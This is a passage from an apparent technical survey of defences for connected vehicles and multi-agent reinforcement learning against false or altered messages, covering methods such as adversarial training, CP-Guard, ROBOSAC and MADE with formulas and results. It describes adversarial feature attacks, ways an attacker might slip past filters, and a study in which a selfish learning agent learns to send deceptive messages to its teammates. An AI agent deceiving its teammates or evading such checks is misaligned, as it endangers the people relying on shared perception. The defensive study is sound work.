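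Each sender transmits its uncertainty map with its features, which adds about 0.4 per cent to the data. The ego vehicle then computes, in every cell,

λⱼ = vⱼ(1 − Uⱼ) / (v₀(1 − U₀) + … + vₙ(1 − Uₙ))

Here vⱼ is 1 if the cell lies within vehicle *j*'s field of view and 0 otherwise. (The published formula also has a learned scale factor, but it appears in both the numerator and the denominator and practically cancels.) The network processes the weighted sum further, then adds it to the ego vehicle's own features.

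This could help with the phantom car behind the lorry, because the density of lidar points indicates whether vehicle B can see the side road. A clear view of an empty road yields many points, so B's evidence that nothing is there gets substantial weight, unlike in Where2comm. Suppose certainty (1 − U) at the side road is 0.1 for the ego vehicle and 0.7 for A, and the weights apply directly to the three probabilities as before. If B's view is blocked, its certainty is also 0.1, the fused value is 0.72, and the ego vehicle detects the car that A reports. If B can see the road as well as A can, its certainty is 0.7, the fused value falls to 0.47, and the ego vehicle ignores the report.

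However, A computes its own uncertainty map. If A declares a certainty of 1 instead of 0.7, the fused value rises to 0.54 and the phantom reappears. The physical label makes an honest sender's map more accurate, but it doesn't stop a dishonest sender from changing the map before sending it.

The uncertainty map improved detection substantially when senders were honest. On DAIR-V2X, replacing the confidence map in Where2comm with the uncertainty map raised AP at 0.7 overlap from 0.489 to 0.547. Within Yang and colleagues' own network, AP was 0.559 with no map, 0.565 with a confidence map and 0.611 with the uncertainty map. Using the measured point density directly gave 0.608, so nearly all of the gain came from the measurement rather than from learning to predict it. The complete system did not lose accuracy on clean data, where it beat every method it was compared with.

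Yang and colleagues do not describe training on corrupted messages. In testing, they added position errors with a standard deviation of up to 1 metre and delays of up to 500 milliseconds, and their system still outperformed the others. Point density probably contributed little to this robustness, because a message full of lidar points still has low uncertainty when it is half a second old or a metre out of place. The robustness more likely comes from other parts of the design, such as keeping the ego vehicle's features.

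### Random errors and computed errors

Experiments by Tu and colleagues give a fairly direct reason to doubt that a network that copes with faults also copes with attacks. They also used V2VNet and simulated lidar, and changed each number in a shared feature map by at most 0.1. Random changes did not harm detection, but changes computed by an attacker who knew the network reduced AP from 0.82 to 0.08 in a group of two vehicles (the ego vehicle and the attacker).

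Training on random noise prepares a network for smaller shifts in its detection score than an attacker can cause. Random changes mostly cancel out, since some push the network towards detecting a car and others push it away. An attacker chooses changes that all push the same way. As a rough illustration, if 10,000 features can each move the score by 0.001 in either direction, random changes typically move it by about 0.1 (0.001 times the square root of 10,000), while coordinated changes move it by 10.

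Fault labels have a different weakness. Vadivelu and colleagues label messages by position errors alone, so a message counts as clean if an attacker reports its position accurately but adds one invented car to an otherwise accurate feature map. The attention layer would probably give this message a high weight, and because each message has a single weight, the invented car would get it too.

Fault training seems more likely to help against falsified positions than against invented or hidden objects. A falsified position displaces the map just as a satellite positioning error does, so an attention layer trained on position errors could reduce the message's weight whatever the cause. The test with constant offsets also suggests this, although nobody chose those offsets to mislead. Both judgments are inferences, since neither Vadivelu and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested their systems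 on deliberate attacks. Without such a test, I would not count fault training as protection against invented or hidden objects.

Adding honest vehicles reduces the harm from an attack, even without training on attacks. In experiments by Tu and colleagues, average precision (AP) with one attacker rose from 0.08 in a group of two to 0.52 in a group of four and 0.76 in a group of six. Replacing the average inside V2VNet with a median raised AP in the group of six from 0.76 to 0.86 under attack, but lowered it from 0.93 to 0.91 without an attacker, because a median also discards information from honest senders.

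### Adversarial training

The direct way to prepare for computed changes is to train on them. Tu and colleagues chose the network's parameters θ to solve

min over θ of the average of { max over δ of L(G(F(x₀), …, F(xᵢ) + δ, …, F(xₙ))) }, with every entry of δ between −0.1 and 0.1

F turns each vehicle's sensor data x into a feature map, G fuses the maps and detects objects, and L is the ordinary detection loss. For each training example, a simulated attacker looks for the change δ to one vehicle's message that harms detection most. Training then adjusts the network to find the correct boxes despite this change. These boxes are the only labels, and nothing in the training data marks which message was altered.

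The table gives AP at 0.7 overlap for groups of four vehicles, including the ego vehicle. When there were several attackers, they computed their changes jointly.

| Attackers in training | No attacker | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 3 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.899 | 0.523 | 0.283 | 0.121 |
| 1 | 0.901 | 0.900 | 0.820 | 0.753 |
| 2 | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.889 | 0.883 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.895 | 0.889 | 0.885 |

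Training against one attacker slightly improved average precision (AP) on clean data, while training against three attackers lowered it by less than half a percentage point.

The last column indicates that the network learned to get useful information from corrupted messages rather than ignore them. With three attackers in a group of four, every message the ego vehicle receives is corrupted. A network that ignored these messages would have only its own sensors left, and should do worse than a vehicle with one honest collaborator, which reached 0.82. This network reached 0.885, though the comparison is approximate because the groups may not have driven through identical scenes.

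That is possible because each corrupted message is a genuine feature map with a small change added. Adversarial training apparently taught the network to disregard the change, so the attackers' real observations still improved detection. This defence works very well against small changes, but the network has not learned to distrust the attackers' messages. If the size of the change is unlimited, an attacker can replace the features of an empty side road with those of a car, leaving no genuine observation of that place to recover.

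In these experiments, the only attack that differed from those used in training had more attackers. A network trained against one attacker scored 0.753 against three, compared with 0.885 for a network trained against three. Tu and colleagues conclude that full protection requires training against a threat at least as strong as the real one. They did not test the protection against larger changes or against an attacker trying to hide one particular car.

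Li, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Among Us*, object to adversarial training mainly because it requires knowledge of the attack, which the defender often lacks. Their own method instead compares the results of sampled groups of collaborators. Other researchers have tried to improve adversarial training by combining it with other techniques. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Collaborative Object Detection Under Adversarial Attacks*, add estimates of how uncertain the network's output is.

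*Robust Collaborative Perception* (Poibrenski, Nozarian and colleagues, 2025) combines adversarial training with a check for consensus among vehicles. In tests on the simulated V2XSet data, with four types of attack and two fusion methods, the combination beat either method alone at several attack strengths. It also improved average precision (AP) on clean data by at least 5 per cent, a much larger gain than Tu and colleagues found. The test was demanding in that the attackers knew the network, but the attacks were untargeted, meaning they aimed to cause errors in general instead of one particular dangerous error.

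### Labelled examples of malicious features

Adversarial training makes the detector more robust without identifying malicious senders. In *CP-Guard+*, Hu, Tao and colleagues (2025) instead trained a separate classifier to decide whether each sender is malicious, so that the ego vehicle can exclude it before fusion. Training the classifier requires examples from both honest and attacking vehicles. Existing datasets contained only honest ones, so the team built CP-GuardBench, a collection of feature maps from both.

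The experiments corrupt a map in five ways. FGSM takes a single step, changing every feature in the direction that most increases the detection loss. BIM and PGD take many smaller steps of the same kind. C&W solves a different optimisation problem, and the fifth method adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise without optimisation. The attacker knows the network's parameters, which is realistic if all vehicles must run the same network.

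The classifier first subtracts the collaborator's aligned feature map from the ego vehicle's. ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, then condenses the difference into 2,048 numbers and labels the sender honest or malicious. Honest and malicious maps look very similar, and honest ones vary widely from scene to scene, so the team added a second loss to the usual classification loss to push the two classes apart.

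This dual-centred contrastive loss works on the lists of 2,048 numbers, treated as vectors. Training first computes the average honest vector and the average malicious vector, which are the two centres. It then subtracts from every vector the centre of its own class. For two vectors *m* and *n* of the same class, the loss is

ℓ(m, n) = −log [ exp(cos(m, n)/τ) / Σₒ exp(cos(m, o)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over all vectors *o* of the other class. The cosine is 1 when two centred vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions, and τ controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences. (As printed, the paper's definitions select the wrong pairs; this version follows its description in words.)

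With τ set to 1, suppose a same-class pair has a cosine of 0.8 and there are two vectors in the other class. If their cosines with *m* are also 0.8, the loss is 0.69. If they are 0.1 and −0.3, the loss is −0.19. Training therefore turns the vectors of one class away from those of the other. The total loss is

L = (classification loss) + α × (dual-centred contrastive loss)

where α is a fixed number that balances the two terms. An ordinary contrastive loss also pushes the classes apart, but in doing so it can scatter the honest examples. Measuring from the centres is meant to keep each class compact. It can't do so perfectly, because vectors measured from their own average add up to zero and so cannot all point the same way. In the team's tests the extra loss nonetheless improved detection, and did better than an ordinary contrastive loss.

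Hu, Tao and colleagues trained on four of the five attack methods and tested on the fifth, leaving out each method in turn. The table shows the share of malicious senders detected when no feature changed by more than 0.25.

| Attack | Included in training (%) | Left out of training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| BIM | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| C&W | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| FGSM | 94.2 | 79.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 92.9 | 81.0 |

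The perfect scores for PGD and BIM are limited evidence that the classifier can detect attacks it wasn't trained on, because the two methods are closely related and when one was left out, the other was still in the training data. The result for C&W is better evidence. The FGSM result is discouraging because the share of attackers missed rose from about 6 to 20 per cent when it was left out, even though FGSM, like PGD and BIM, follows the gradient of the loss. Accuracy was above 95 per cent in every held-out test, but the paper's figures imply that about four in five examples were honest, so a classifier that never flagged anyone would be about 80 per cent accurate.

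Excluding the attackers restored most of the lost detection performance. On V2X-Sim, with one attacker and the same limit of 0.25, CP-Guard+ raised average AP at 0.5 overlap from 0.252 to 0.719, compared with 0.799 when there was no attacker. With two attackers and a limit of 0.5, it raised AP from 0.013 to 0.636. Some loss is unavoidable because excluding a vehicle also removes its honest observations.

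With all five attacks in training, the classifier wrongly flagged about 0.09 per cent of honest senders on clean data, and up to 0.6 per cent in the held-out tests. At the lower rate, an ego vehicle that checks four honest collaborators ten times a second would wrongly exclude one about every 28 seconds if errors were independent. In practice, errors would probably cluster in difficult scenes, where the ego vehicle may need its collaborators most.

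The classifier may also struggle to tell honest messages from false ones because its input is the difference between two maps. A position error that shifts an honest collaborator's map changes this difference, and so does useful new information. When a lorry blocks the ego vehicle's view, honest and false reports of a hidden car both differ from the ego vehicle's own map. The classifier can separate them only if the attack leaves recognisable traces in the features. Small computed changes evidently do, but an attacker who copies the features of a real car into the empty side road might leave very few.

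## 2020–2026: reinforcement-learning policies with unreliable teammates

In the systems described so far, a message's weight mostly affects what a vehicle detects. In reinforcement learning, each agent combines its own observations with the messages it receives and chooses an action using a learned rule called a policy. Training adjusts the policy to increase a reward, which may, for example, include a penalty for collisions.

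The reward gives little information about individual messages, because it may come many steps after a message and depends on what every agent did. A collision, for example, does not show which sender misled whom. Most of the defences below therefore use other information as well as the reward.

Nearly all the tests used games or small grid worlds. The only driving task was a traffic grid, which Das and colleagues used to test TarMAC. The main methods date from 2020 to 2023. Later papers on the problem include *IBGP* (2024) and *Robust Coordination under Misaligned Communication via Power Regularization* (2024), while Trust-MARL and SafeCoop deal with driving decisions directly.

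### A selfish agent learns to mislead

Agents can learn to send false messages even when nobody programs an attack. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) first trained a cooperative team whose members summed their neighbours' messages without weighting individual senders. The researchers then replaced one member with an agent that learned to maximise only its own reward, while the other agents' policies stayed fixed.

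The selfish agent learned what to send because its messages influenced its teammates' actions. Its parameters moved in the direction

g = average of { Aₛ × (∇log π₁(a₁) + … + ∇log π_N(a_N)) }

Here πⱼ(aⱼ) is the probability that agent *j* gave to the action it took, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the selfish agent's parameters. Aₛ, the advantage, measures how much better the selfish agent did than expected. If a teammate turns away and leaves an area free for the selfish agent, Aₛ is positive, and training shifts the selfish agent towards messages that make such turns more likely.

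In the first task, six agents had to visit every free cell of a grid, and each earned a reward for entering a cell that no agent had visited. The second task was a variant in which only cells in the right half counted. In the third, 16 agents travelled to assigned goals and could not share a cell. The table gives the average return (total reward) per agent.

| Task | Original team | Selfish agent silent: team / selfish | Selfish agent sends: team / selfish | After the team retrains: team / selfish |
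|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grid | 67.1 | 58.6 / 45.5 | 45.6 / 103.7 | 60.8 / 32.9 |
| Right half | 52.9 | 47.5 / 27.6 | 34.8 / 90.9 | 50.8 / 10.4 |
| Assigned goals | 29.1 | 28.0 / 17.8 | 8.9 / 37.7 | 27.1 / 5.6 |

In the third task, the selfish agent did nearly all its harm through its messages, since it barely affected the team when silent. To see what the messages contained, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another network to reconstruct a sender's observations from its message. The reconstructions were accurate for cooperative agents but false for the selfish one. When the agents worked in separate areas and did not compete for cells, the selfish agent gained nothing by communicating. Road vehicles also compete, for instance for gaps in traffic, but the experiments did not test this.

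The team recovered most of its losses when it resumed training alongside the selfish agent. The selfish agent then did worse than if it had stayed silent. However, the team had trained with that particular agent, and a vehicle on the road cannot retrain for every unfamiliar sender it meets.

### Comparing messages from nearby agents

*Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) presents a defence that needs no examples of attackers. It relies on nearby agents usually seeing related things. Each agent compresses its observation into a short list of numbers and sends a mean and standard deviation for each number. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of how values vary across space, learns from honest observations how closely the numbers from two positions should agree.

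The receiver considers three explanations for each message: it is true, it describes a plausible scene unrelated to the sender's surroundings, or it describes an implausible scene. The receiver calculates how probable each combination of explanations is for the whole neighbourhood, including itself. It then adds up the probabilities of the combinations in which a given sender is truthful. The total, *c*, scales that sender's contribution to the fused features. With one sender and one kind of lie, the calculation reduces to Bayes' rule:

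c = P(data | true) × P(true) / [P(data | true) × P(true) + P(data | lie) × P(lie)]

Suppose each agent's observation is a single number drawn from a standard bell curve, and the receiver starts with a 0.9 probability that the sender is truthful. Its own number is 1, and the sender is so close that the model expects a correlation of 0.9 between the two. If the message is also 1, *c* rises to 0.97. If the message is −1, *c* falls to about 0.003. If the sender is so far away that the expected correlation is zero, *c* stays at 0.9 whatever number arrives, because a true message and a plausible lie are then equally likely. (The actual method compares whole distributions, but the same principle applies.)

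The distant sender resembles vehicle A in the lorry example, because the ego vehicle's own view provides little to compare with A's report.

Mitchell and colleagues tested the filter against three kinds of attacker. A "naive" attacker trains as if there were no filter, a "cautious" one keeps its messages within the normal range, and an "omniscient" one trains directly against the filter. In one test, six agents each saw a small patch of a photograph and had to decide whether the photograph showed an aeroplane or a car. Without the filter, accuracy was 0.750 with honest senders, 0.502 with one naive attacker (no better than guessing) and 0.549 with one cautious attacker. With the filter, accuracy was 0.762, 0.752 and 0.735 respectively, but an omniscient attacker still reduced it to 0.635.

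The filter also needs an upper limit on the number of attackers. In a group of eight with two cautious attackers, accuracy was 0.578 when the filter allowed for only one and 0.748 when it allowed for two. Overestimating the number lowered accuracy only slightly. With one attacker, accuracy was 0.768 when the filter allowed for one and 0.751 when it allowed for three.

The second test again used the grid-covering task and the selfish agent. The table shows how much of the free space all six agents together had covered after 58 steps.

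| Group | Method | Area covered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All cooperative | No communication | 45.9 |
| All cooperative | Messages, no filter | 71.9 |
| All cooperative | Messages, filter | 70.4 |
| All cooperative | Messages, median | 50.9 |
| One naive selfish agent | Messages, no filter | 44.5 |
| One naive selfish agent | Messages, filter | 64.9 |
| One omniscient selfish agent | Messages, filter | 56.5 |

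In the grid task, taking the median of the messages instead of their sum removed most of the benefit of communication, even when every agent was honest. Each agent knew about cells that the others had not seen, and a median discards information that only one agent has. In the experiments of Tu and colleagues, a median had reduced the accuracy of honest groups very little, probably because the vehicles had overlapping views of the same objects.

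Mitchell and colleagues also point out that any filter that hardly affects honest teams must let through an attacker whose messages are close enough to honest ones. They therefore suggest judging a filter by the most damage an attack can do while getting past it. Their own filter uses only the messages from a single moment, and they propose also using past messages and checking whether a sender's behaviour fits its claimed observations.

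### Repairing altered messages

Giving a message less weight also reduces the influence of any true information in it. In *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2021) instead tried to recover the original message. They first trained an attacker to change one agent's messages. The attacker's reward was the negative of the team's reward, with a penalty for large changes, which would be easier to notice.

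The defence consists of two networks. An anomaly detector estimates the probability that a message is malicious, and a reconstructor rewrites the messages that the detector flags. Training maximises

J = (reward objective) + β₁ × (agreement with the true labels) − β₂ × (squared repair error)

where β₁ and β₂ set the importance of the last two terms. The labels mark the messages that the attacker altered, and the repair error is the distance between the rewritten message and the original. Xue and colleagues added the labels because reward alone gave the detector too little guidance among the huge number of possible messages. The reconstructor also trained on honest messages, which it learned to leave unchanged, so that a false alarm would do less harm.

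On the traffic grid, with one malicious car among up to five, TarMAC's success rate fell from 99.9 to 87.2 per cent, and the filter raised it to 96.4 per cent. In the hard version, with up to 20 cars, the rate fell from 94.9 to 88.8 per cent, and was 93.2 per cent with the filter. The last two figures have margins of error of seven to eight percentage points, so they do not establish that the filter helped in the hard version.

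A predator-and-prey game gave clearer evidence about attackers that adapt. Three agents hunted six prey and communicated through CommNet. The attacker's changes did little harm at the start of training, when they were still random. After training, they cut the team's return by 40 per cent in one version of the game and 33 per cent in the other. The filter recovered most of the loss. Xue and colleagues then froze the filter and let the attacker train against it, and the return fell again, by about 30 and 20 per cent.

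To make the filter harder to exploit, they trained a population of attackers and filters. In each round, the method:

1. plays every attacker against every filter and records the team's return;
2. calculates a mixture of attackers and a mixture of filters such that neither side could do better by changing its own mixture;
3. trains a new attacker against the filter mixture and a new filter against the attacker mixture, then adds both to the population.

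This raised the average return by 2 to 11 per cent compared with a single filter in the predator game and in battles from the video game StarCraft II, including battles with two attackers among four agents. In the traffic grid, where returns are negative, it reduced losses by 4 to 5 per cent. These gains are modest, and the method covers only the kinds of attack that its attackers can learn.

The reconstructor's only input is the altered message, so it can restore the original only if the attacker has left enough of it intact. These tests penalized the attacker for large changes, which made that more likely, but a real attacker could replace the message entirely.

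### Voting over small groups of messages

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, let the attacker put anything in a message but assume that fewer than half of the messages are false. Using only honest messages, they train a policy to act on the agent's own history and *k* randomly chosen messages. In operation, the agent runs this policy on every group of *k* messages and combines the resulting actions. It takes the most common action if the actions are separate choices, such as braking or accelerating, and the median if they are continuous, such as a speed.

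A false message can affect only the groups that contain it. For continuous actions, the guarantee therefore requires that more than half of the groups be clean. With *n* messages, of which *f* are false, the condition is

(n − f choose k) > ½ × (n choose k)

where "n choose k" is the number of different groups of *k* that *n* messages can form. Suppose an agent receives ten messages and two are false. There are 45 possible pairs, and 28 of them come entirely from the eight honest messages. Since 28/45 is about 62 per cent, pairs satisfy the condition. There are 120 possible triples, of which 56 are clean, or about 47 per cent, so triples do not.

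When the condition holds, the median lies between the lowest and highest values that clean groups produce. If clean groups suggest speeds between 40 and 50 miles per hour, the attacker cannot push the result outside that range. The action can still be unsafe. If some clean groups suggest steering left around an obstacle and others suggest steering right, the range includes driving straight into it.

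When the agent chooses among separate actions, the guarantee needs a stricter condition, because clean pairs can split their votes. In the example, 17 pairs contain at least one false message. Suppose 15 clean pairs vote to brake, 13 vote to slow down gently, and the attackers make the other 17 vote to accelerate. Accelerating wins, although most pairs are clean. The guarantee therefore requires the winning action to have more than 17 votes, which means at least one clean pair chose it. The agent can check this at every step, provided its assumption about the number of false messages is correct.

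In driving, a vehicle may receive too few messages for the guarantee to hold. OPV2V scenes average about three connected vehicles, so the ego vehicle typically receives two messages. If one is false, only half of the single-message groups are clean, and no group size satisfies the condition. With three messages and one false, the guarantee for continuous actions holds only if each group contains one message.

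Voting can also discard a correct message. If vehicle A is the only one of ten senders that can see the hidden car, its message appears in 9 of the 45 pairs. The 36 pairs that contain no report of the car can outvote the other 9.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on a food-collecting game with nine agents and a stock-management task with ten, using pairs of messages. The strongest attackers used reinforcement learning to minimise one victim's reward. With one or two attackers, the victim's reward stayed close to its level without an attack. With three, which is more than the guarantee covers, the victim's reward was higher than with the other methods tested.

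Adversarial training did no better than training without a defence, and under the strongest attacks agents trained either way sometimes did worse than an agent that ignored all messages. Tu and colleagues had found adversarial training very effective, but only against small changes to messages. The difference supports the earlier concern that their defence might not protect against an attacker who completely replaces a message's content.

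### Scoring each message's reliability

Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, trained a network to estimate how far an agent should rely on each message. They decided against repairing messages because an attacker can replace a useful message, and the receiver has no other source for what it contained. They also decided against removing suspicious messages because the receiver can rarely be certain that a message has been tampered with, and a threshold for removal is hard to choose.

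An ordinary policy network mixes all messages together in a way that makes it hard to tell how a change in one weight will affect the action. Yu and colleagues therefore built a decomposable policy, in which each message adds its own separate preferences for the available actions:

v = b(h) + w₁ × g(o, m₁) + … + wₙ × g(o, mₙ)

Here *o* is the agent's current observation and *h* is its memory, which includes that observation. The term b(h) gives a base preference for each action, g(o, mⱼ) gives the preferences that message *j* adds, and wⱼ is the message's reliability, between 0 and 1. A softmax turns the totals in *v* into action probabilities.

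Suppose a car can brake or continue, and its base preferences are 0 for braking and 1 for continuing. Without messages, the probability of braking is 27 per cent. Vehicle A then reports a car in the side road, and its message adds 3 to the preference for braking before weighting. If the message has a weight of 1, the totals are 3 for braking and 1 for continuing, and the probability of braking is 88 per cent. With a weight of 0.1, the totals are 0.3 and 1, and the probability is 33 per cent.

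Yu and colleagues prove that giving a message more weight always raises the probability of the action it most favours and lowers the probability of the action it least favours. The weights need not add up to one.

Training has three stages. The policy first learns from reward, with honest messages and every weight set to 1. The trained policy then generates labelled examples. A third of the messages stay unchanged, a third become random numbers, and a third receive a change computed to make the best action less likely. The "best action" is the one the policy would most probably choose if no message had been altered. A message counts as reliable if

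g(o, mⱼ) for the best action > the average of g(o, mⱼ) over all actions

In the last stage, a classifier learns to predict this label from the agent's memory, its observation and the message. The classifier's estimated probability that the message is reliable becomes wⱼ. Computing the labels requires the original messages, so the labels are available only in training.

In the example, A's message adds 3 to braking and 0 to continuing, an average of 1.5. If the hidden car exists and braking is the best action, the message counts as reliable because 3 is more than 1.5. If the road is empty and continuing is best, it counts as unreliable because 0 is less than 1.5. Now suppose the car exists but vehicle B's view is blocked, and B sends a message that adds 0 to braking and 0.5 to continuing. This message counts as unreliable even though B honestly reported what it sensed. An altered message can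 count as reliable if it favours the best action.

The labels therefore indicate whether a message supports the right action, rather than whether its sender is honest. That suits choosing an action, but a low score would be poor grounds for reporting a vehicle to a misbehaviour authority.

The tests used three games with five agents each: collecting food, finding a stationary prey on a grid, and a treasure hunt in which each agent knows where its own treasure is but needs others to collect it. Every message, whichever agent sent it, had a set probability of being altered, either by random noise or by one of three attacks that searched for a harmful change. The defense performed best overall, measured by the time the agents took to finish, ahead of TarMAC (the undefended baseline), adversarial training and the voting method of Sun and colleagues.

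The test attacks all differed from those used in training, but two of them followed the gradient of the same objective as the computed changes in the training data. The results are therefore weaker evidence of how well the method handles unfamiliar kinds of attack.

The vote performed poorly in these games even when no message was altered. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the vote discarding information that only one agent has. Group size may also have contributed. Each agent receives four messages, and if one is false, only half of the possible pairs exclude it, which is not a majority. Protection against one false message therefore requires groups of a single message. Random alteration can also break the assumption that most messages are honest. When each message has a 0.3 probability of being altered, as in some of the team's tests, at least two of the four would be false in about 35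 per cent of steps.

In another experiment, Yu and colleagues replaced the classifier with an ideal one that always predicted the correct label. The ideal classifier gave the most robust results, and the real one came closer to those results in games where it made fewer mistakes. The labels therefore seem to be a sound target, and the difficulty is predicting them from what the receiver knows.

That difficulty is greatest when a message contains information the receiver cannot get elsewhere, a limitation Yu and colleagues acknowledge. In their example of a successful check, a message gives a target's location, but the receiver has already searched there and found nothing. An ego vehicle whose view of the side road is blocked has no comparable evidence against A's report.

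## 2023–2026: accepting or rejecting whole vehicles

Yu, Qiu and colleagues chose not to remove suspicious messages, partly because it is hard to set a threshold for removing them. Several defences for collaborative perception do use a threshold. They apply hard exclusion, giving each sender a weight of either one or zero.

The best argument for exclusion is that a message with a weight of zero cannot harm the fused map, whatever it contains. A small weight offers only partial protection, because a sender's effect on the map is its weight times the feature values it sends. A message with a weight of 0.05 and a value 20 times larger than normal contributes as much as a normal message with a weight of 1. However, the ego vehicle first has to identify the right sender to exclude, and the methods below differ mainly in how they do this.

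### ROBOSAC: testing random groups

In *Among Us*, Li and colleagues start from the idea that honest collaborators should mostly confirm what the ego vehicle already sees. Their method, ROBOSAC, adapts a standard technique for fitting a model to data that contain some bad points. For each lidar frame, the ego vehicle:

1. detects objects from its own features alone;
2. chooses a random group of collaborators, fuses their features with its own and detects objects again;
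3. matches the boxes in the two results and measures how well they agree;
4. uses the fused result if the agreement is close enough, and otherwise draws another group.

If the ego vehicle runs out of draws, it uses its own detections. Any sender outside the accepted group has no influence on that frame, even if it is honest.

Suppose there are five collaborators, one of them an attacker, and the ego vehicle wants a group of three. Of the ten possible groups, four exclude the attacker, so a random group is clean with probability 0.4. The chance of at least one clean group in *N* independent draws is

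1 − (1 − 0.4)^N

Nine draws fall just short of 99 per cent, so the ego vehicle needs ten. With two attackers, only one of the ten groups is clean, so the probability of drawing it falls to 0.1 and the ego vehicle needs 44 draws.

Li and colleagues give lower limits of 7 and 19 draws for these two cases. Their formula treats the members of a group as independent, as if the same vehicle could appear twice. In their measurements with two attackers, the ego vehicle needed 10.4 draws on average, which is closer to the 10 predicted by the exact count than to the formula's figure of about 4.6. Nineteen draws were enough in 86 per cent of frames, instead of the intended 99 per cent.

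Every draw requires another pass through the network. On the team's graphics card, detection took 17 milliseconds for the ego vehicle alone and 27 milliseconds for each group drawn. The simulated V2X-Sim data have five frames a second, which leaves time for about seven draws per frame. A lidar that scans ten times a second would leave time for three. Ten draws would take nearly 0.3 seconds, and 44 would take about 1.2 seconds.

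A smaller number of draws still helps, as the results for one attacker among five collaborators show. AP here is at 0.5 overlap.

| Method | AP | Frames with a clean group found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All messages, no defence | 0.397 | – |
| Ego vehicle alone | 0.635 | – |
| ROBOSAC, 1 draw | 0.698 | 45 |
| ROBOSAC, 3 draws | 0.748 | 77 |
| ROBOSAC, 7 draws | 0.773 | 100 |
| Three honest collaborators | 0.780 | – |
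| Five honest collaborators | 0.813 | – |

The last two rows give a rough idea of how much improvement is lost by leaving out honest vehicles. Three honest collaborators provide about four-fifths of the improvement that five provide, so a group that omits some honest vehicles can still be useful.

ROBOSAC also handled a change of attack better than adversarial training did. A network trained against the PGD attack reached an AP of 0.756 against PGD but only 0.432 against C&W. ROBOSAC reached 0.779 against PGD and 0.745 against C&W, because it checks for damage to the detections and does not need examples of the attack.

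The main practical difficulty is choosing the group size, which depends on the number of attackers. In Li and colleagues' method, the ego vehicle starts by trusting every other vehicle and tries smaller groups when larger ones fail. In their tests, the method estimated the share of attackers within about three frames on average, but they assumed the share stayed fixed.

They also suggest reusing an accepted group while the same vehicles stay nearby, which raised processing speed from 14 to 37 frames per second. I would be cautious about this, because an attacker could behave honestly until the ego vehicle accepts it and then send false data.

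### CP-Guard: dividing the group in half

CP-Guard, by Hu and colleagues, replaces the random draws with a systematic search. The ego vehicle splits its collaborators in half, fuses each half's features with its own and compares each result with its own view. It accepts every vehicle in a half that passes, and keeps splitting a half that fails until it has isolated the attackers or found enough honest vehicles.

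The search works well when there are many collaborators and few attackers. With 16 collaborators and one attacker, it takes 8 checks, compared with 16 if the ego vehicle tests each sender separately. With five collaborators, it saves few or no checks. In the team's comparison, it averaged between 4.8 and 8 checks, depending on the number of attackers, while testing each sender separately would have taken five. Its advantage over ROBOSAC is clearer in the worst case, where it took 8 checks and ROBOSAC took 46.

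CP-Guard labels the ground by type, such as road, pavement or vehicle, instead of drawing boxes around objects. Its measure of agreement is

agreement = Σ w·p₀·p₁ / Σ w·(p₀ + p₁)

where p₀ is the probability that the ego vehicle gives to a label at one place, p₁ is the probability after fusion, and *w* gives rare labels more weight. The sums run over all places and labels. Two identical maps with no uncertainty score 0.5, and maps with nothing in common score 0. The ego vehicle accepts a group whose score is above a threshold. (The paper's printed algorithm reverses this comparison, but the explanation in the text is clear.)

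CP-Guard's results depend heavily on the threshold. Hu and colleagues scored the labels by average overlap, as in the When2com tests. The score was 40.5 with honest collaborators, 37.1 for the ego vehicle alone and 14.3 under a PGD attack without a defence. CP-Guard raised the score under attack to 39.3 with a threshold of 0.08. At 0.02, the ego vehicle accepted the attacker and the score fell to 26.0. At 0.15, it rejected so many honest vehicles that the score was 37.5, barely higher than for the ego vehicle alone.

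The team chose 0.08 because it gave the best results in these tests. A vehicle on the road could not tune the threshold this way because it lacks the correct labels. ROBOSAC was less sensitive to the threshold in its own tests, where AP stayed between 0.761 and 0.780 as the threshold changed from 0.1 to 0.5.

*CP-uniGuard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to object detection and adjusts the threshold automatically, using two sliding windows over recent data. This should help when traffic or visibility changes, but a patient attacker may be able to influence the threshold if false messages enter the windows before the ego vehicle recognises them as false.

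The CP-Guard+ team objects that ROBOSAC needs to know the share of attackers in advance. This is only partly fair, because ROBOSAC includes a procedure for estimating that share. The team also criticises CP-Guard+, its own feature classifier, for needing training examples from malicious vehicles.

### MADE: two tests for each sender

*MADE* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) tests each sender separately, with thresholds set using data from honest senders. The ego vehicle compares what it detects alone with what it detects after adding that sender's message.

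The first test measures whether the message damages the ego vehicle's existing detections. It pairs the boxes before and after fusion and computes for each pair

box loss = max(p − p′, 0) + (1 − overlap)

where *p* and p′ are the confidence before and after. If a car's confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and the two boxes overlap by 0.6, the loss is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. The test then averages the losses for each class of object. A gain in confidence costs nothing, so the ego vehicle does not penalise a collaborator for making it more certain.

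In the second test, the ego vehicle subtracts its own processed feature map from the map it gets after adding the collaborator. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reproduce its input, then reproduces the difference. Zhao and colleagues trained it only on differences between honest vehicles, so it should reproduce the unfamiliar patterns that an attack creates poorly.

To turn each loss into a decision, MADE compares it with losses from honest messages:

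p-value = (1 + number of honest examples with a loss at least as large) / (1 + number of honest examples)

If nine of 999 honest examples have a loss at least as large as the new message's, the p-value is 10/1,000, or 0.01. MADE rejects a sender if either p-value is at most 0.025 or both are at most 0.05. The procedure is designed to reject about 5 per cent of honest messages, if new honest messages resemble the examples.

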